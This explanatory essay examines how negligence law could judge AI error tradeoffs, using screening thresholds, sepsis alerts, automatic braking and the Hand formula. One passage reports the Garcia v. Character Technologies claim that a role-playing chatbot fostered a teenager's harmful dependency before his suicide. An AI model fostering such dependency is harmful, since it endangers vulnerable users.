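# Reasonable care as a legal standard for AI error tradeoffs

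## What is reasonable care, and where do AI systems trade one error for another?

Under the civil law of negligence, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom they owed it. Negligence covers car crashes, botched operations and badly built scaffolding, and lawyers in the United States and England now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system that acts under uncertainty can make two opposite kinds of error. Software that reads X-rays, for example, may miss a tumour or report one that does not exist. Whoever sets it up has to make an error tradeoff, deciding how many mistakes of one kind to accept to avoid the other. Negligence law looks like a promising way to judge that choice, because courts have always dealt with people who acted without knowing the outcome, and have never required them to be right every time. Few AI cases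 have reached the courts so far, however, so much of the argument rests on older law and on lawyers' views of how it will apply to AI.

### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires in the circumstances. They must also show that this failure caused harm of a kind the law compensates, typically bodily injury or property damage. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence* notes that some jurisdictions and textbooks split causation into two elements. Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Proximate causation rules out harm that was too remote or too hard to foresee.

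English law is much the same. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by a team of barristers. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarizes the statement's view that there is no conceptual reason why courts cannot apply negligence law to AI harms.

Most of the difficulty lies in breach. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law that H2O's *Breach of Duty* quotes, a person acts negligently by failing to exercise "reasonable care under all the circumstances". The main factors are the likelihood of harm, its severity, and the burden of preventing it. The Hand formula combines these factors, requiring a precaution if its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent.

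Courts measure the defendant against an imagined reasonable person, so inexperience is no excuse. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of drivers: a professional racer and a teenager with a new licence owe the same care. Choi carries this over to the people who build AI models. A hobbyist could not plead ignorance of a technique in common use, and a company could not shelter behind industry practice if the whole industry lagged. Nobody, on the other hand, would have to adopt cutting-edge research before it was well established. (For doctors and some other professionals, the accepted practice of the profession largely sets the standard.)

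A bad outcome does not prove a breach. In an example from the policy group Fathom, driving at night is risky but not negligent, whereas speeding round the bends of a residential street at night is negligent. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, discusses a clinician who reasonably uses an AI tool, gets a wrong output and harms the patient. The clinician will argue that relying on the tool was reasonable, and if the court agrees, the claim fails, however badly hurt the patient is. Equally, carelessness that harms no one gives no one a claim. Choi's driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but cannot be sued. If two doctors make the same decision on the same information, and one patient dies while the other recovers, either both doctors fell below the standard of care or neither did, though only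 the dead patient's family has a claim to bring.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it for defective products, but Whittaker notes that the Act probably does not cover software that is not part of a physical object.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Breast screening software shows the tradeoff. It scores each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for how suspicious it looks and flags those that reach a cut-off, called the decision threshold. Strictly, this threshold is the estimated probability above which a system flags a case or acts on it, but many commercial products use a score that ranks cases without being a true probability. A flag on a healthy breast is a false positive, or false alarm, while a cancer that scores below the threshold is a false negative, or miss. With a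 lower threshold, the system catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms.

In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using images of 1,200 breasts from the UK's national screening programme. They compared a Lunit product with 1,258 human readers who had each read some of the same images. Lunit paid for the study but took no part in it.

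| Reader | Cancerous breasts missed (of 318) | False alarms (of 882) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, threshold 10 (the maker's recommendation) | 36 | 111 |
| AI, threshold 4.5 | 25 | about 184 |
| Average human reader | 40 | 184 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 4.5 caught 11 more cancers and produced about 73 more false alarms, six or seven for each extra cancer. That ratio would be far higher in real screening, because more than a quarter of the breasts in this test had cancer. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch programme in which fewer than 8 women in 1,000 had cancer. If the software kept the same error rates there, it would produce about 300 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it caught. The rates would not be exactly the same, since the British test used deliberately hard cases, but the estimate gives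 an idea of how much the tradeoff depends on who is screened.

The Dutch study gives a firmer estimate for human readers. Twenty-one radiologists rated how suspicious each scan looked on a sliding scale during their normal work. Based on those ratings, flagging one more scan in every hundred would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 scans, or one for about 34 extra flags. Flagging one fewer in every hundred would miss 0.65 more cancers per 1,000, or one for about 15 flags avoided. Each further drop in the threshold therefore finds fewer additional cancers per extra flag. Van der Waal and colleagues think the Dutch readers' current threshold is about right. Yet the Dutch programme aims to recall fewer than 2.5% of women, while two American studies they cite put the best rate at 12–14% and 7–9%. Differences in how often women attend and how common the disease is explain some of that gap. Some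 of it presumably also reflects how much the people setting the target care about needless recalls.

A stored score can make causation easier to prove in a later lawsuit. Clyde & Co expects claimants to struggle with causation where nobody can reproduce what proper use of an AI tool would have generated. But if a missed cancer scored 7 and the threshold was 10, a threshold of 5 would have flagged it. It is much harder to say whether the hospital should have chosen 5. To decide that, a court would have to count the healthy women, none of them parties to the case, who would have been called back at the lower threshold.

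Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A better system can reduce both. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the combinations of catches and false alarms a system can produce, with each threshold corresponding to a point on the curve. A better model's curve has fewer false alarms for the same share of catches. With its threshold at 10.5, Lunit's product caught about the same share of cancers as the average human reader, but it raised 107 false alarms compared with the reader's 184.

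The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI, found an improvement of this sort. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. The software sorted scans for reading by one radiologist or two and helped them spot suspicious areas, so the gain came from the radiologists and the software together. An upgrade can also improve detection of some cancers but not others. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newer version of a mammography product gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%,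 but did no better than the old version on cancers that surfaced between screening rounds.

A hospital can sometimes reduce both missed cancers and false alarms by changing the threshold for flagging scans, without changing the model. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one product on 22,673 Swiss scans from three makes of X-ray machine. Scans from the Philips machine got much lower scores than the rest, so a single threshold of 23 flagged 5.0% of them and 23.5% of the Siemens scans. Using a separate threshold for each machine (16, 30 and 37) cut the overall share of flagged scans from 18.6% to 12.7% and found two more cancers. Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same scans, so a hospital might see a smaller gain, and results on the Philips machine stayed poor. Still, on these figures the single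 threshold flagged about 1,300 more scans over two years without finding any extra cancers, which is hard to defend as a tradeoff.

### Braking for shadows, refusing questions

Automatic braking involves the same choice, with less time to make it. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Teslas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the investigation, describes a typical complaint in which a car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The regulator identified no collisions. Tesla had updated the software early in 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA still declined to rule out a defect.

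False alarms can be dangerous when they trigger a vehicle's brakes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) on Daimler trucks covers 347 reports of possible false emergency braking. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death.

An Uber test car made the opposite error in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and killed a pedestrian. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The system classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so they used a feature called "action suppression", which held back any planned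 braking for one second and handed control to the human operator. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Better perception might have spared the pedestrian without causing more needless stops. The one-second pause was a tradeoff because it reduced needless stops by delaying necessary ones.

A chatbot's refusal is the equivalent of a flag. Someone who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous may be a worried parent or may be planning self-harm, and both can ask in the same words. If a developer makes the chatbot more cautious so that it answers fewer people at risk, it will also turn away more parents. These errors are harder to count than missed cancers, because there is no equivalent of a biopsy to show afterwards which requests were dangerous. Litigation has begun anyway. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged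 that her son's harmful dependency on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. Fathom reports that the court let her negligence claim proceed based on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks when they released the product.

### Who controls the tradeoff

Several parties usually share responsibility for these choices. A developer builds an AI model or an application based on one. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own services or operations, and a user operates it or relies on its output. One company can fill more than one role. Uber, for example, developed the driving system that it put on the road in Tempe.

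The developer, deployer and clinicians who use a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, each make different decisions. The developer, Epic, sells a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic's design determines how well the model separates patients who will develop sepsis from those who will not, and therefore which combinations of missed cases and false alarms a hospital can choose from. Epic also recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation. Each health system, as deployer, picks its own threshold and can have the model adjusted to its own patients. The clinicians decide how to respond to an alert, and many hospitals let them mute alerts temporarily.

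*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the unadjusted model on nearly 32,000 hospital stays around Boston, during which clinicians saw none of its scores. At a threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases, with six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the model's ability to tell who would develop sepsis fell almost to chance, even though neither Epic nor the hospital would have changed the model or the threshold. This was probably because early false alarms silenced later warnings that mattered.

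The study's figure of six false alerts for each true one counts by hospital stay. When the study counted by individual prediction instead, the same model at the same threshold gave 24. A court hearing a claim over a missed case of sepsis would need to know which figure to use and what figure would have been good enough. Can the law define an acceptable tradeoff, and can a court tell, after someone has been harmed, whether the defendant met that standard?

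## How does weighing costs against benefits yield an acceptable error rate?

The best-known American test for breach comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* was tied up at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour for the US government and five other barges moored outside it. A tug came to move a barge from the next pier. Two men from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines until they were satisfied, then cast off a rope that joined the two groups of barges. Soon afterwards the *Anna C*'s lines gave way and all six barges drifted downriver, where a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs that came to help had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. Its attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. The barge tipped over, lost its flour and sank.

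The tug's side had been careless with the lines. The harder question was whether the barge's owner, the Conners company, had also been careless in leaving it unattended. If so, the company would recover less in damages. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, reviewed a century of decisions about unattended barges, found no general rule and explained why there could be none. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), he wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), how serious the injury would be if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this test, known as the Hand formula, an owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

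Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that the danger was greater in a crowded harbour, and in wartime New York tugs were moving barges in and out all day. He weighed this against the burden on the bargee, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the man had an excuse for his absence. Because this bargee had made up his excuse, Conners bore a third of the loss from the sinking. It recovered in full for the propeller damage, because a bargee on board would not have stopped the barges from breaking loose.

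### One precaution at a time

Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so a precaution's benefit in the formula is the amount by which it reduces expected harm. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, gives the example of a railway whose trains have a 50% chance each year of starting a crop fire. The average fire does $200,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $100,000 a year. Spark arresters would cost $35,000 a year and cut the chance of a fire to 30%, reducing expected damage by $40,000 a year, so a railway without them is negligent. Electrifying the line would prevent every fire, but it would cost $200,000 a year to save $100,000, so the railway need not do it.

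Now suppose that electrification cost only $98,000 a year. It would pass the test compared with doing nothing. But spark arresters would already prevent $40,000 of the damage. Electrifying the line instead would cost another $63,000 a year and prevent only another $60,000 of damage, so it would fail. Under this marginal form of the Hand formula, the law requires each further precaution only if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. A hospital needs a similar stopping point when it sets a decision threshold, because it can always lower the threshold a little and catch a few more cases.

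### Likelihood, gravity and cost in English law

English courts weigh much the same factors without using a formula. They consider how likely an accident is, how serious it would be, and how costly or difficult it would be to prevent.

The leading case on seriousness of injury is *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A council garage hand who was already blind in one eye hit a bolt with a hammer, and a metal splinter blinded the other. His employer had given him no goggles. One witness had never seen a mechanic wear them for such work in 37 years. The Court of Appeal thought that only the chance of an accident mattered, and that this was no higher for the garage hand than for anyone else. The Lords ruled in his favour. Even Lord Simonds, who dissented on the result, agreed that an employer must consider how much worse the injury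 would be for this man.

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club had not been negligent because the likelihood of injury was so low. A batsman had hit a ball nearly 100 yards, over a fence whose top stood 17 feet above the pitch, and it struck Miss Stone outside her house. About six balls had reached the road in 38 years. Lord Reid thought the case was close to the borderline and would have decided it differently if the risk had been more than extremely small.

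Fifteen years later, Lord Reid considered a small risk that was easy to remove, in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), known as *The Wagon Mound No.2*. A ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding set the oil alight. Such a fire was very unlikely, but a vigilant engineer would have noticed the leak early and could easily have stopped it, so the ship's operator, Overseas Tankship, lost. Lord Reid said a reasonable man would neglect even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as considerable expense, and "would weigh the risk against the difficulty of eliminating it".

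An English judge has to take error statistics seriously where they exist. *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020) concerned a woman who was hit in the eye by a cricket ball as she walked through a London park. The trial judge awarded her damages and remarked that the number of games played there did not really matter. The High Court reversed him, partly for that remark. The pitches had between 225 and 317 bookings a year, the park had at least 10 million visits, and a manager who had worked for the council since 1989 knew of no similar injury in the borough. The judge should have weighed that record, although it did not settle the case.

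English courts also count the burden of a precaution across every case in which the defendant would have had to take it. In *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, Gilles (2002) identifies this principle in the leading judgments. A patient whose bleed the software missed may point out that a second look at her scan would have taken a radiologist five minutes. But nobody knew beforehand that her scan needed one, so the burden is a second look at every scan that resembled hers, which turns her complaint about one miss into a complaint about the threshold.

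### From the formula to a threshold

Suppose that software estimates the probability, p, that a brain scan shows a bleed. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, each measured against what the same case would have cost with the right answer. If the software flags the scan, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the precaution here. Its expected cost corresponds to B in the Hand formula, and the expected cost of silence corresponds to PL. The software should flag the scan when

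(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing by the bracket gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, it is one half. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1/501, or about 0.2%, and the software should flag even a scan that is almost certainly normal. The break-even ratio, C_FN / C_FP, is the number of false positives worth accepting to avoid one false negative.

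The derivation assumes that p is a true probability, so that about 2 in every 100 scans with an estimate of 2% show a bleed. A hospital whose product gives only a ranking score can find the same point by counting the errors at each setting and applying the marginal test to each step from one setting to the next.

### Ten thousand scans

In this invented example, a hospital runs 10,000 scans through its software, and 200 of them show a bleed. The hospital can choose among three settings. A miss costs $100,000 on average, counting both the patients who come to no harm and those who die or suffer brain damage. The last two columns show the total cost of errors if a false alarm costs $200 and if it costs $2,000.

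| Setting | Bleeds missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 9,800) | Extra false alarms per extra bleed caught | Total cost, false alarm at $200 | Total cost, false alarm at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 490 | – | $2,098,000 | $2,980,000 |
| B | 10 | 1,176 | 69 | $1,235,200 | $3,352,000 |
| C | 8 | 2,940 | 882 | $1,388,000 | $6,680,000 |

If a false alarm costs $200, the break-even ratio is 500 false alarms per avoided miss. Moving from A to B adds 686 false alarms and avoids 10 misses, or about 69 false alarms per avoided miss. The hospital would spend $137,200 to prevent $1,000,000 of harm, so reasonable care requires the move. Moving from B to C adds 1,764 false alarms and avoids only 2 misses, or 882 false alarms per avoided miss. The hospital would spend $352,800 to prevent $200,000 of harm, so reasonable care does not require this move. The threshold formula gives the same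 answer. Of the 696 extra scans that B flags, 1.4% show a bleed, well above the 0.2% threshold, compared with 0.1% of the extra scans that C flags.

On these numbers, a hospital that misses 5% of bleeds and wrongly flags 12% of healthy patients can still have taken reasonable care, and it would then owe nothing to the ten patients whose bleeds it missed.

A claimant's lawyer might try to make C look like a requirement by leaving B out. The comparison then averages the large gain from moving A to B with the poor return from moving B to C. Moving straight from A to C adds 2,450 false alarms and avoids 12 misses, or about 204 false alarms per miss avoided, which is well under 500.

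A hospital that stayed at A would be in breach, but not all of its 20 missed patients could recover damages. B would have caught ten of them. Two more had bleeds that only C would have caught, and the hospital had no duty to use C. No setting would have helped the other eight, so the breach did not cause their harm, just as the bargee's absence did not cause the hole in Conners's barge.

If a false alarm costs $2,000, the break-even ratio drops to 50. The 69 false alarms per miss are now too many, so A is good enough. The acceptable number of missed bleeds has doubled, even though the software and its errors have not changed.

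### What is an injury worth?

The result in the example depended heavily on valuing a miss at $100,000. At $1,000,000, the break-even ratio would be 5,000 and the hospital would have to use C. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, separates the facts that go into the Hand formula from the judgement that compares them. He imagines a surgeon who could order $1,000 of tests to avoid a 1% chance that the patient will lose the use of a leg. The tests are worthwhile if the use of a leg is worth more than $100,000 ($1,000 divided by 1%), but medical evidence cannot establish whether it is.

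Legal theorists disagree about how to make that judgement, and Gilles sets out five approaches:

- Richard Posner and William Landes use the amounts people would pay, with the aim of maximising wealth.
- Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell count effects on welfare.
- Gregory Keating asks what balance of freedom and security would be a fair basis for cooperation.
- Ronald Dworkin also uses willingness to pay, but in the service of equal resources.
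- James Gordley rejects the arithmetic and relies on a prudent person's sense of the lesser evil.

Two courts could accept the Hand formula, agree on every error count in the table and still choose different settings.

Anyone who sets a threshold judges how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, whether or not they write down a figure. Van der Waal and colleagues thought the threshold in Dutch breast screening was about right. On their data, a lower threshold would have caused about 33 more false alarms for each extra cancer found, and a higher one would have avoided about 14 for each extra cancer missed. Their view implies that missing a cancer is between 14 and 33 times as bad as a false alarm. A court could work out such a range for any hospital that had measured the effect of moving its threshold, and ask the hospital to defend it.

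The harm from a miss also varies between patients. *Paris* suggests that a hospital should take account of a patient it knows to be especially vulnerable, such as someone on blood-thinning drugs, for whom a missed bleed is more dangerous. If a miss would do that patient twice the harm, the threshold should be about half as high. A hospital that used the same threshold for everybody could therefore fail to take reasonable care of a few vulnerable patients, even if the threshold suited most of the others.

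### Whose costs count?

False alarms take up hospital staff time, but they also harm patients, who may face more radiation, a needless procedure or a frightening night on a ward. The usual version of the Hand formula leaves out those harms to patients. *Harmful Precautions* (Perry, 2023) shows that American courts have nearly always compared the victim's expected harm with the cost of prevention to the defendant alone. In the paper's example, a bus driver could slow down at a cost to himself of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm, but his passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and their late arrival would cost patients $480. The usual test makes the driver negligent for not slowing down, although slowing down would cost $530 in total to prevent $500 of harm.

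The two prices for a false alarm in the scan example could both apply to a single hospital, if each false alarm costs the hospital $200 and the patient $1,800. A court that counts only the hospital's costs will require B, while a court that counts everyone's will accept A. Perry argues for counting everyone's, as long as the defendant could reasonably have foreseen them. Judge Posner made the same point in passing in 1999, when he wrote that a precaution against one accident may make another more likely and that this added risk is a cost of the precaution. Very few courts have acted on this point. Perry's argument seems especially strong for threshold choices, since lowering the threshold itself adds false alarms.

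Even *Carroll Towing* is unclear about whose burden counts. Judge Hand weighed the bargee's freedom to go ashore, although the owner's care was in question. Perry finds the shift baffling.

English judges have been readier to look beyond the defendant. In the House of Lords judgment in *Tomlinson v Congleton BC* (2003), a man had injured himself diving in a shallow lake, and the issue was whether the council should already have destroyed the lake's beaches to keep swimmers out. Lord Hoffmann criticised the Court of Appeal for ignoring the families who played there harmlessly. Parliament has since provided, in section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, that a court may consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent a desirable activity or discourage people from taking part in it. A hospital could use that section to argue that a very low threshold would flood its radiologists with alerts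 until it had to switch the software off. Lord Hoffmann also denied that the balance between risk and liberty was a matter for experts. Courts would listen to a safety organisation about how to prevent accidents, he said, but would strike the balance themselves. On that view, a professional body's recommended threshold would be evidence of what is possible and would not settle what is reasonable. (In medicine the profession's own practice usually sets the standard, with *Helling v. Carey* the famous American exception.)

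### Was a better model available?

The table treats the software as fixed. Suppose a rival product would miss 10 bleeds and raise only 490 false alarms. Compared with A, it would prevent $1,000,000 of harm per 10,000 scans. Compared with B, it would catch no more bleeds and avoid only 686 false alarms, worth $137,200 at $200 each. If switching cost $300,000 per 10,000 scans, the hospital would not have to buy the rival, because it could get most of the benefit by setting the old software to B. If each false alarm cost $2,000 instead, A would be the best setting of the old software, the rival would save the full $1,000,000, and the hospital would have to switch.

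Gilles notes that English law generally expects claimants to identify the precaution they say the defendant should have taken. If that precaution is a different threshold, the hospital's own records may be enough evidence. If it is a better model, the claimant needs evidence that the product existed at the time, that it worked on patients like those at this hospital, and that the hospital could have bought and installed it at a reasonable price. A claim against the developer is different because a developer can collect more data and retrain the model.

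Precautions can also work better together. In another of Pandya's railway examples, spark arresters cost $50,000 and prevent $40,000 of damage, and a water tank costs $15,000 and prevents $12,500. Neither is worth buying alone, but together they cost $65,000 and prevent $89,500. The hospital might similarly combine a lower threshold with a quick human check that clears most false alarms before anyone wakes the patient. If the check cut the full cost of a false alarm from $200 to $100, the break-even ratio would rise to 1,000 and C would become the required setting. A court that considered the threshold and the check separately could miss that reasonable care requires C.

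### Do courts really do this?

The Hand formula predicts verdicts poorly. Judges and juries rarely calculate anything, and American jurors are typically told only to ask what a reasonable person would have done. They return a verdict without reasons. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, argues that cost-benefit analysis serves mainly as a limit on juries. A judge can throw out a claim if the missing precaution would have cost more than the risk it removed. But when a precaution was plainly worth taking, juries often forgive the defendant for omitting it, even when a driver failed to check a blind spot or a surgical team failed to remove a sponge. Jurors can also turn against a defendant who has openly weighed the costs and benefits.

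English judges give reasons, but Gilles finds that they weigh costs against benefits by intuition. In a typical judgment, the risk was small, the possible injury was serious and the precaution would have been expensive but not exorbitant, so the employer should have taken it. A judgment for the employer reads almost the same, with a few stronger adjectives. Such judgments give little guidance to a hospital that must choose between 10 missed bleeds and 20.

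Balancing costs against benefits may still be the right test. Gilles reports that courts in most American states recognise the Hand formula and that none has clearly rejected balancing. Most of the older cases gave courts little to calculate with, and in *Lewis* an appeal court corrected a judge who had figures and ignored them. Thresholds also differ from the lapses that Grady's juries forgave. A driver forgets a blind spot for a second, but a hospital chooses a threshold deliberately and applies it to every patient for months. That choice is more like a decision to run trains without spark arresters.

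The vagueness of English law could matter more once costs and risks are quantified. Gilles finds that judges sometimes ask whether a precaution costs more than it saves and sometimes whether its cost is disproportionate to the risk. He doubts the difference affects many cases, because judges measure neither side exactly, but he prefers the second wording. In the scan example, moving from B to C costs about 1.8 times the harm it prevents. That fails the first test, but a judge might well not call it disproportionate. English law could therefore require a hospital to use C where the Hand formula would let it stop at B.

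### Trading one person's safety for another's savings

The legal philosophers Ernest Weinrib and Richard Wright object to the weighing itself. They regard negligence as a matter of corrective justice, in which a person who wrongs another must put it right. On this view, the money a defendant saves by exposing someone to danger does not justify the injury. Both scholars draw on English cases, including Lord Reid's statement in *Bolton* that a careful man tries not to create a substantial risk. Read strictly, that statement makes the cost of avoiding a substantial risk irrelevant.

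English case law gives this view little support. Gilles agrees that Lord Reid held something like it. But in the fifteen years after *Bolton*, the House of Lords weighed costs against risks in at least six cases, and Lord Reid did so in every one. Gilles found no later English decision that relied on *The Wagon Mound No.2* for the stricter rule.

The moral objection still stands despite that history, and its strength depends on who bears each error. In the scan example, every patient faces both risks before the scan. At setting A, she has a 0.2% chance of a missed bleed and a 4.9% chance of a false alarm. At B, the chances are 0.1% and 11.8%. She could sensibly prefer either setting, and a hospital that chooses as she would for herself is hardly sacrificing her for anyone else's benefit. Even under a ban on substantial risks, someone would still have to decide whether a risk of one missed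 bleed per thousand scans is substantial. If it is, moving to C would barely help.

Driverless cars are a harder case because needless braking mostly bothers the people inside, while a failure to brake can kill someone outside who gains nothing from a smooth ride. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe traded pedestrians' safety for less needless braking. Cost-benefit reasoning can allow for this unfairness by giving extra weight to outsiders' injuries, as the disproportionate-cost test does for safety in general. A strict rights theorist would say that this still weighs the pedestrian's life against other people's benefits. Heidi Hurd, whose argument Gilles summarises, thinks the two views can be reconciled, because moral prohibitions override any weighing of consequences where they apply and leave the weighing to govern what they do not forbid. Her solution works only if the prohibitions are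 fairly narrow, since a ban on knowingly exposing strangers to any risk of death would also rule out ordinary driving.

### When nobody knows the numbers

Hand doubted that anyone could put numbers on every factor in his formula. In *Moisan v. Loftus*, two years after *Carroll Towing*, he wrote that the burden of taking care was the only factor that could ever be quantified, and often not even that. Statistics might in theory give the probability of an accident, but he wrote that "they never are" available.

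Error rates can now be measured for many AI systems. A hospital can run its software on past scans with known outcomes and count the errors at every setting, which no barge owner could have done. The costs of those errors remain uncertain, but a court may not need exact figures. Setting B is the best of the three for any break-even ratio between about 69 and 882. If a miss costs $100,000, B is best when a false alarm costs between about $113 and $1,458. Two experts could therefore disagree tenfold about the harm a false alarm does and still recommend the same setting. Real software offers many more than three settings, so the range for each would be narrower. A hospital that chooses a setting slightly off the best one should not be in breach for that reason alone.

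Error counts are estimates too, and they are least reliable where errors are few. For disasters too rare to appear in any test, there may be nothing to count. C caught only two more bleeds than B. If C caught four more in a second batch of 10,000 scans, it would add 441 false alarms per miss avoided and would pass the test at a break-even ratio of 500. A court should be slow to find a breach, or to rule one out, on a difference of two patients. It could be much more confident about a hospital that stayed at A. Even if B caught only two more bleeds than A instead of ten, switching to B would add 343 false alarms per miss avoided and would still be worthwhile.

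## Should an AI system be compared with people, with other AI systems, or with both?

The Hand formula compares what a defendant did with what the same defendant could have done at a reasonable cost. It doesn't require a comparison with anyone else, but in practice people usually make one. A juror deciding whether a driverless car braked too late will probably think of how a human driver would have done, and the manufacturer's lawyers will mention how often people crash. There are at least four candidates for the comparator, which is the person, system or group whose performance a court uses to judge the defendant's.

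Suppose that human drivers cause 4 injuries per million miles on average. Drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers cover a tenth of the miles and cause 22 injuries per million, while careful drivers cover the rest and cause 2. AI systems average 1, and the best of them causes 0.5. The table shows how two companies' systems, one causing 3 injuries per million miles and the other 0.8, would fare against each comparator. (All these rates are invented.)

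| Comparator | Rate to match | System at 3.0 | System at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4 | passes | passes |
| Careful human | 2 | fails | passes |
| Best available AI | 0.5 | fails | fails |
| Humans and AI combined, AI driving 10% of miles | 3.7 | passes | passes |
| Humans and AI combined, AI driving 50% of miles | 2.5 | fails | passes |

Comparison with the average human driver would permit a system 50% more dangerous than a careful driver, because drunk drivers raise the average injury rate. Comparison with a careful human, who is closest to the reasonable person of negligence law, would exclude that system. But it would permit one that caused 1.9 injuries per million miles, even if every rival system caused fewer than 1. If the standard were the best AI system, only the market leader would be safe from liability. A system that caused 0.8 injuries per million miles would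 fail, even though it spares four of every five people whom human drivers would have injured.

Strictly, the reasonable person is a standard of conduct and has no injury rate. A driver with a spotless record can still be negligent this afternoon. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, recall a robotaxi run by the company Cruise that dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. A careful driver who knew that someone was under the car would have stayed put. On that comparison the robotaxi fell short, whatever Cruise's overall record. On a comparison of rates, the dragging adds one injury to a total. (Whether a court trying that one injury should hear about the total at all is a separate dispute.)

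### Diamantis's combined benchmark

The last two rows of the table come from *Reasonable AI* by Diamantis (2025), a law professor at the University of Iowa. He argues that comparing AI with reasonable people sets too low a standard, since AI can and should outperform humans at many tasks. Comparing it with other AI is often impossible because there are too few similar systems to form a baseline. He would therefore compare an AI system with all actors, human and AI together, who engage in the same type of conduct, and consider it negligent if it caused injury more often than that group as a whole.

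If H is the human injury rate, A the average AI rate and s the share of miles that AI drives, then

benchmark = s × A + (1 − s) × H

With H at 4 and A at 1, the benchmark is 0.1 + 3.6 = 3.7 when AI drives a tenth of the miles, and 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 when it drives half. The system at 3.0 passes at first but fails once AI drives more than a third of the miles, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

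Diamantis sees three advantages in this benchmark. It is available even where hardly any comparable systems exist, it becomes more demanding as AI improves and spreads, and it gives companies a reason to release "all and only algorithms that make us safer overall". He offers it as a middle way between leaving AI alone and the strict regulation or strict liability that others favour, which he thinks would hold back innovation.

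A company that beats the benchmark owes nothing, even to the most seriously harmed victim. In *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, a Corporate Crime Reporter interview about a draft of the article, Diamantis confirmed that there would be no liability if a car malfunctioned and killed someone but its system met the standard.

Diamantis's test is a big departure from ordinary negligence because it works more like a pass mark than a test of care. Suppose the company whose system causes 0.8 injuries per million miles knows it could cut the rate to 0.7 with a cheap change to its braking threshold. If it doesn't make the change, it is in breach under the Hand formula and must compensate the people whom the change would have saved, but it is not in breach under Diamantis's test. Conversely, the company at 3.0 may have taken every precaution worth its cost and will still have to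 pay once the benchmark drops below its rate. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general principles of tort and contract can already cope with AI and that bespoke rules tend to be brittle. Diamantis's test is a bespoke rule in this sense, even though he presents it as a form of negligence.

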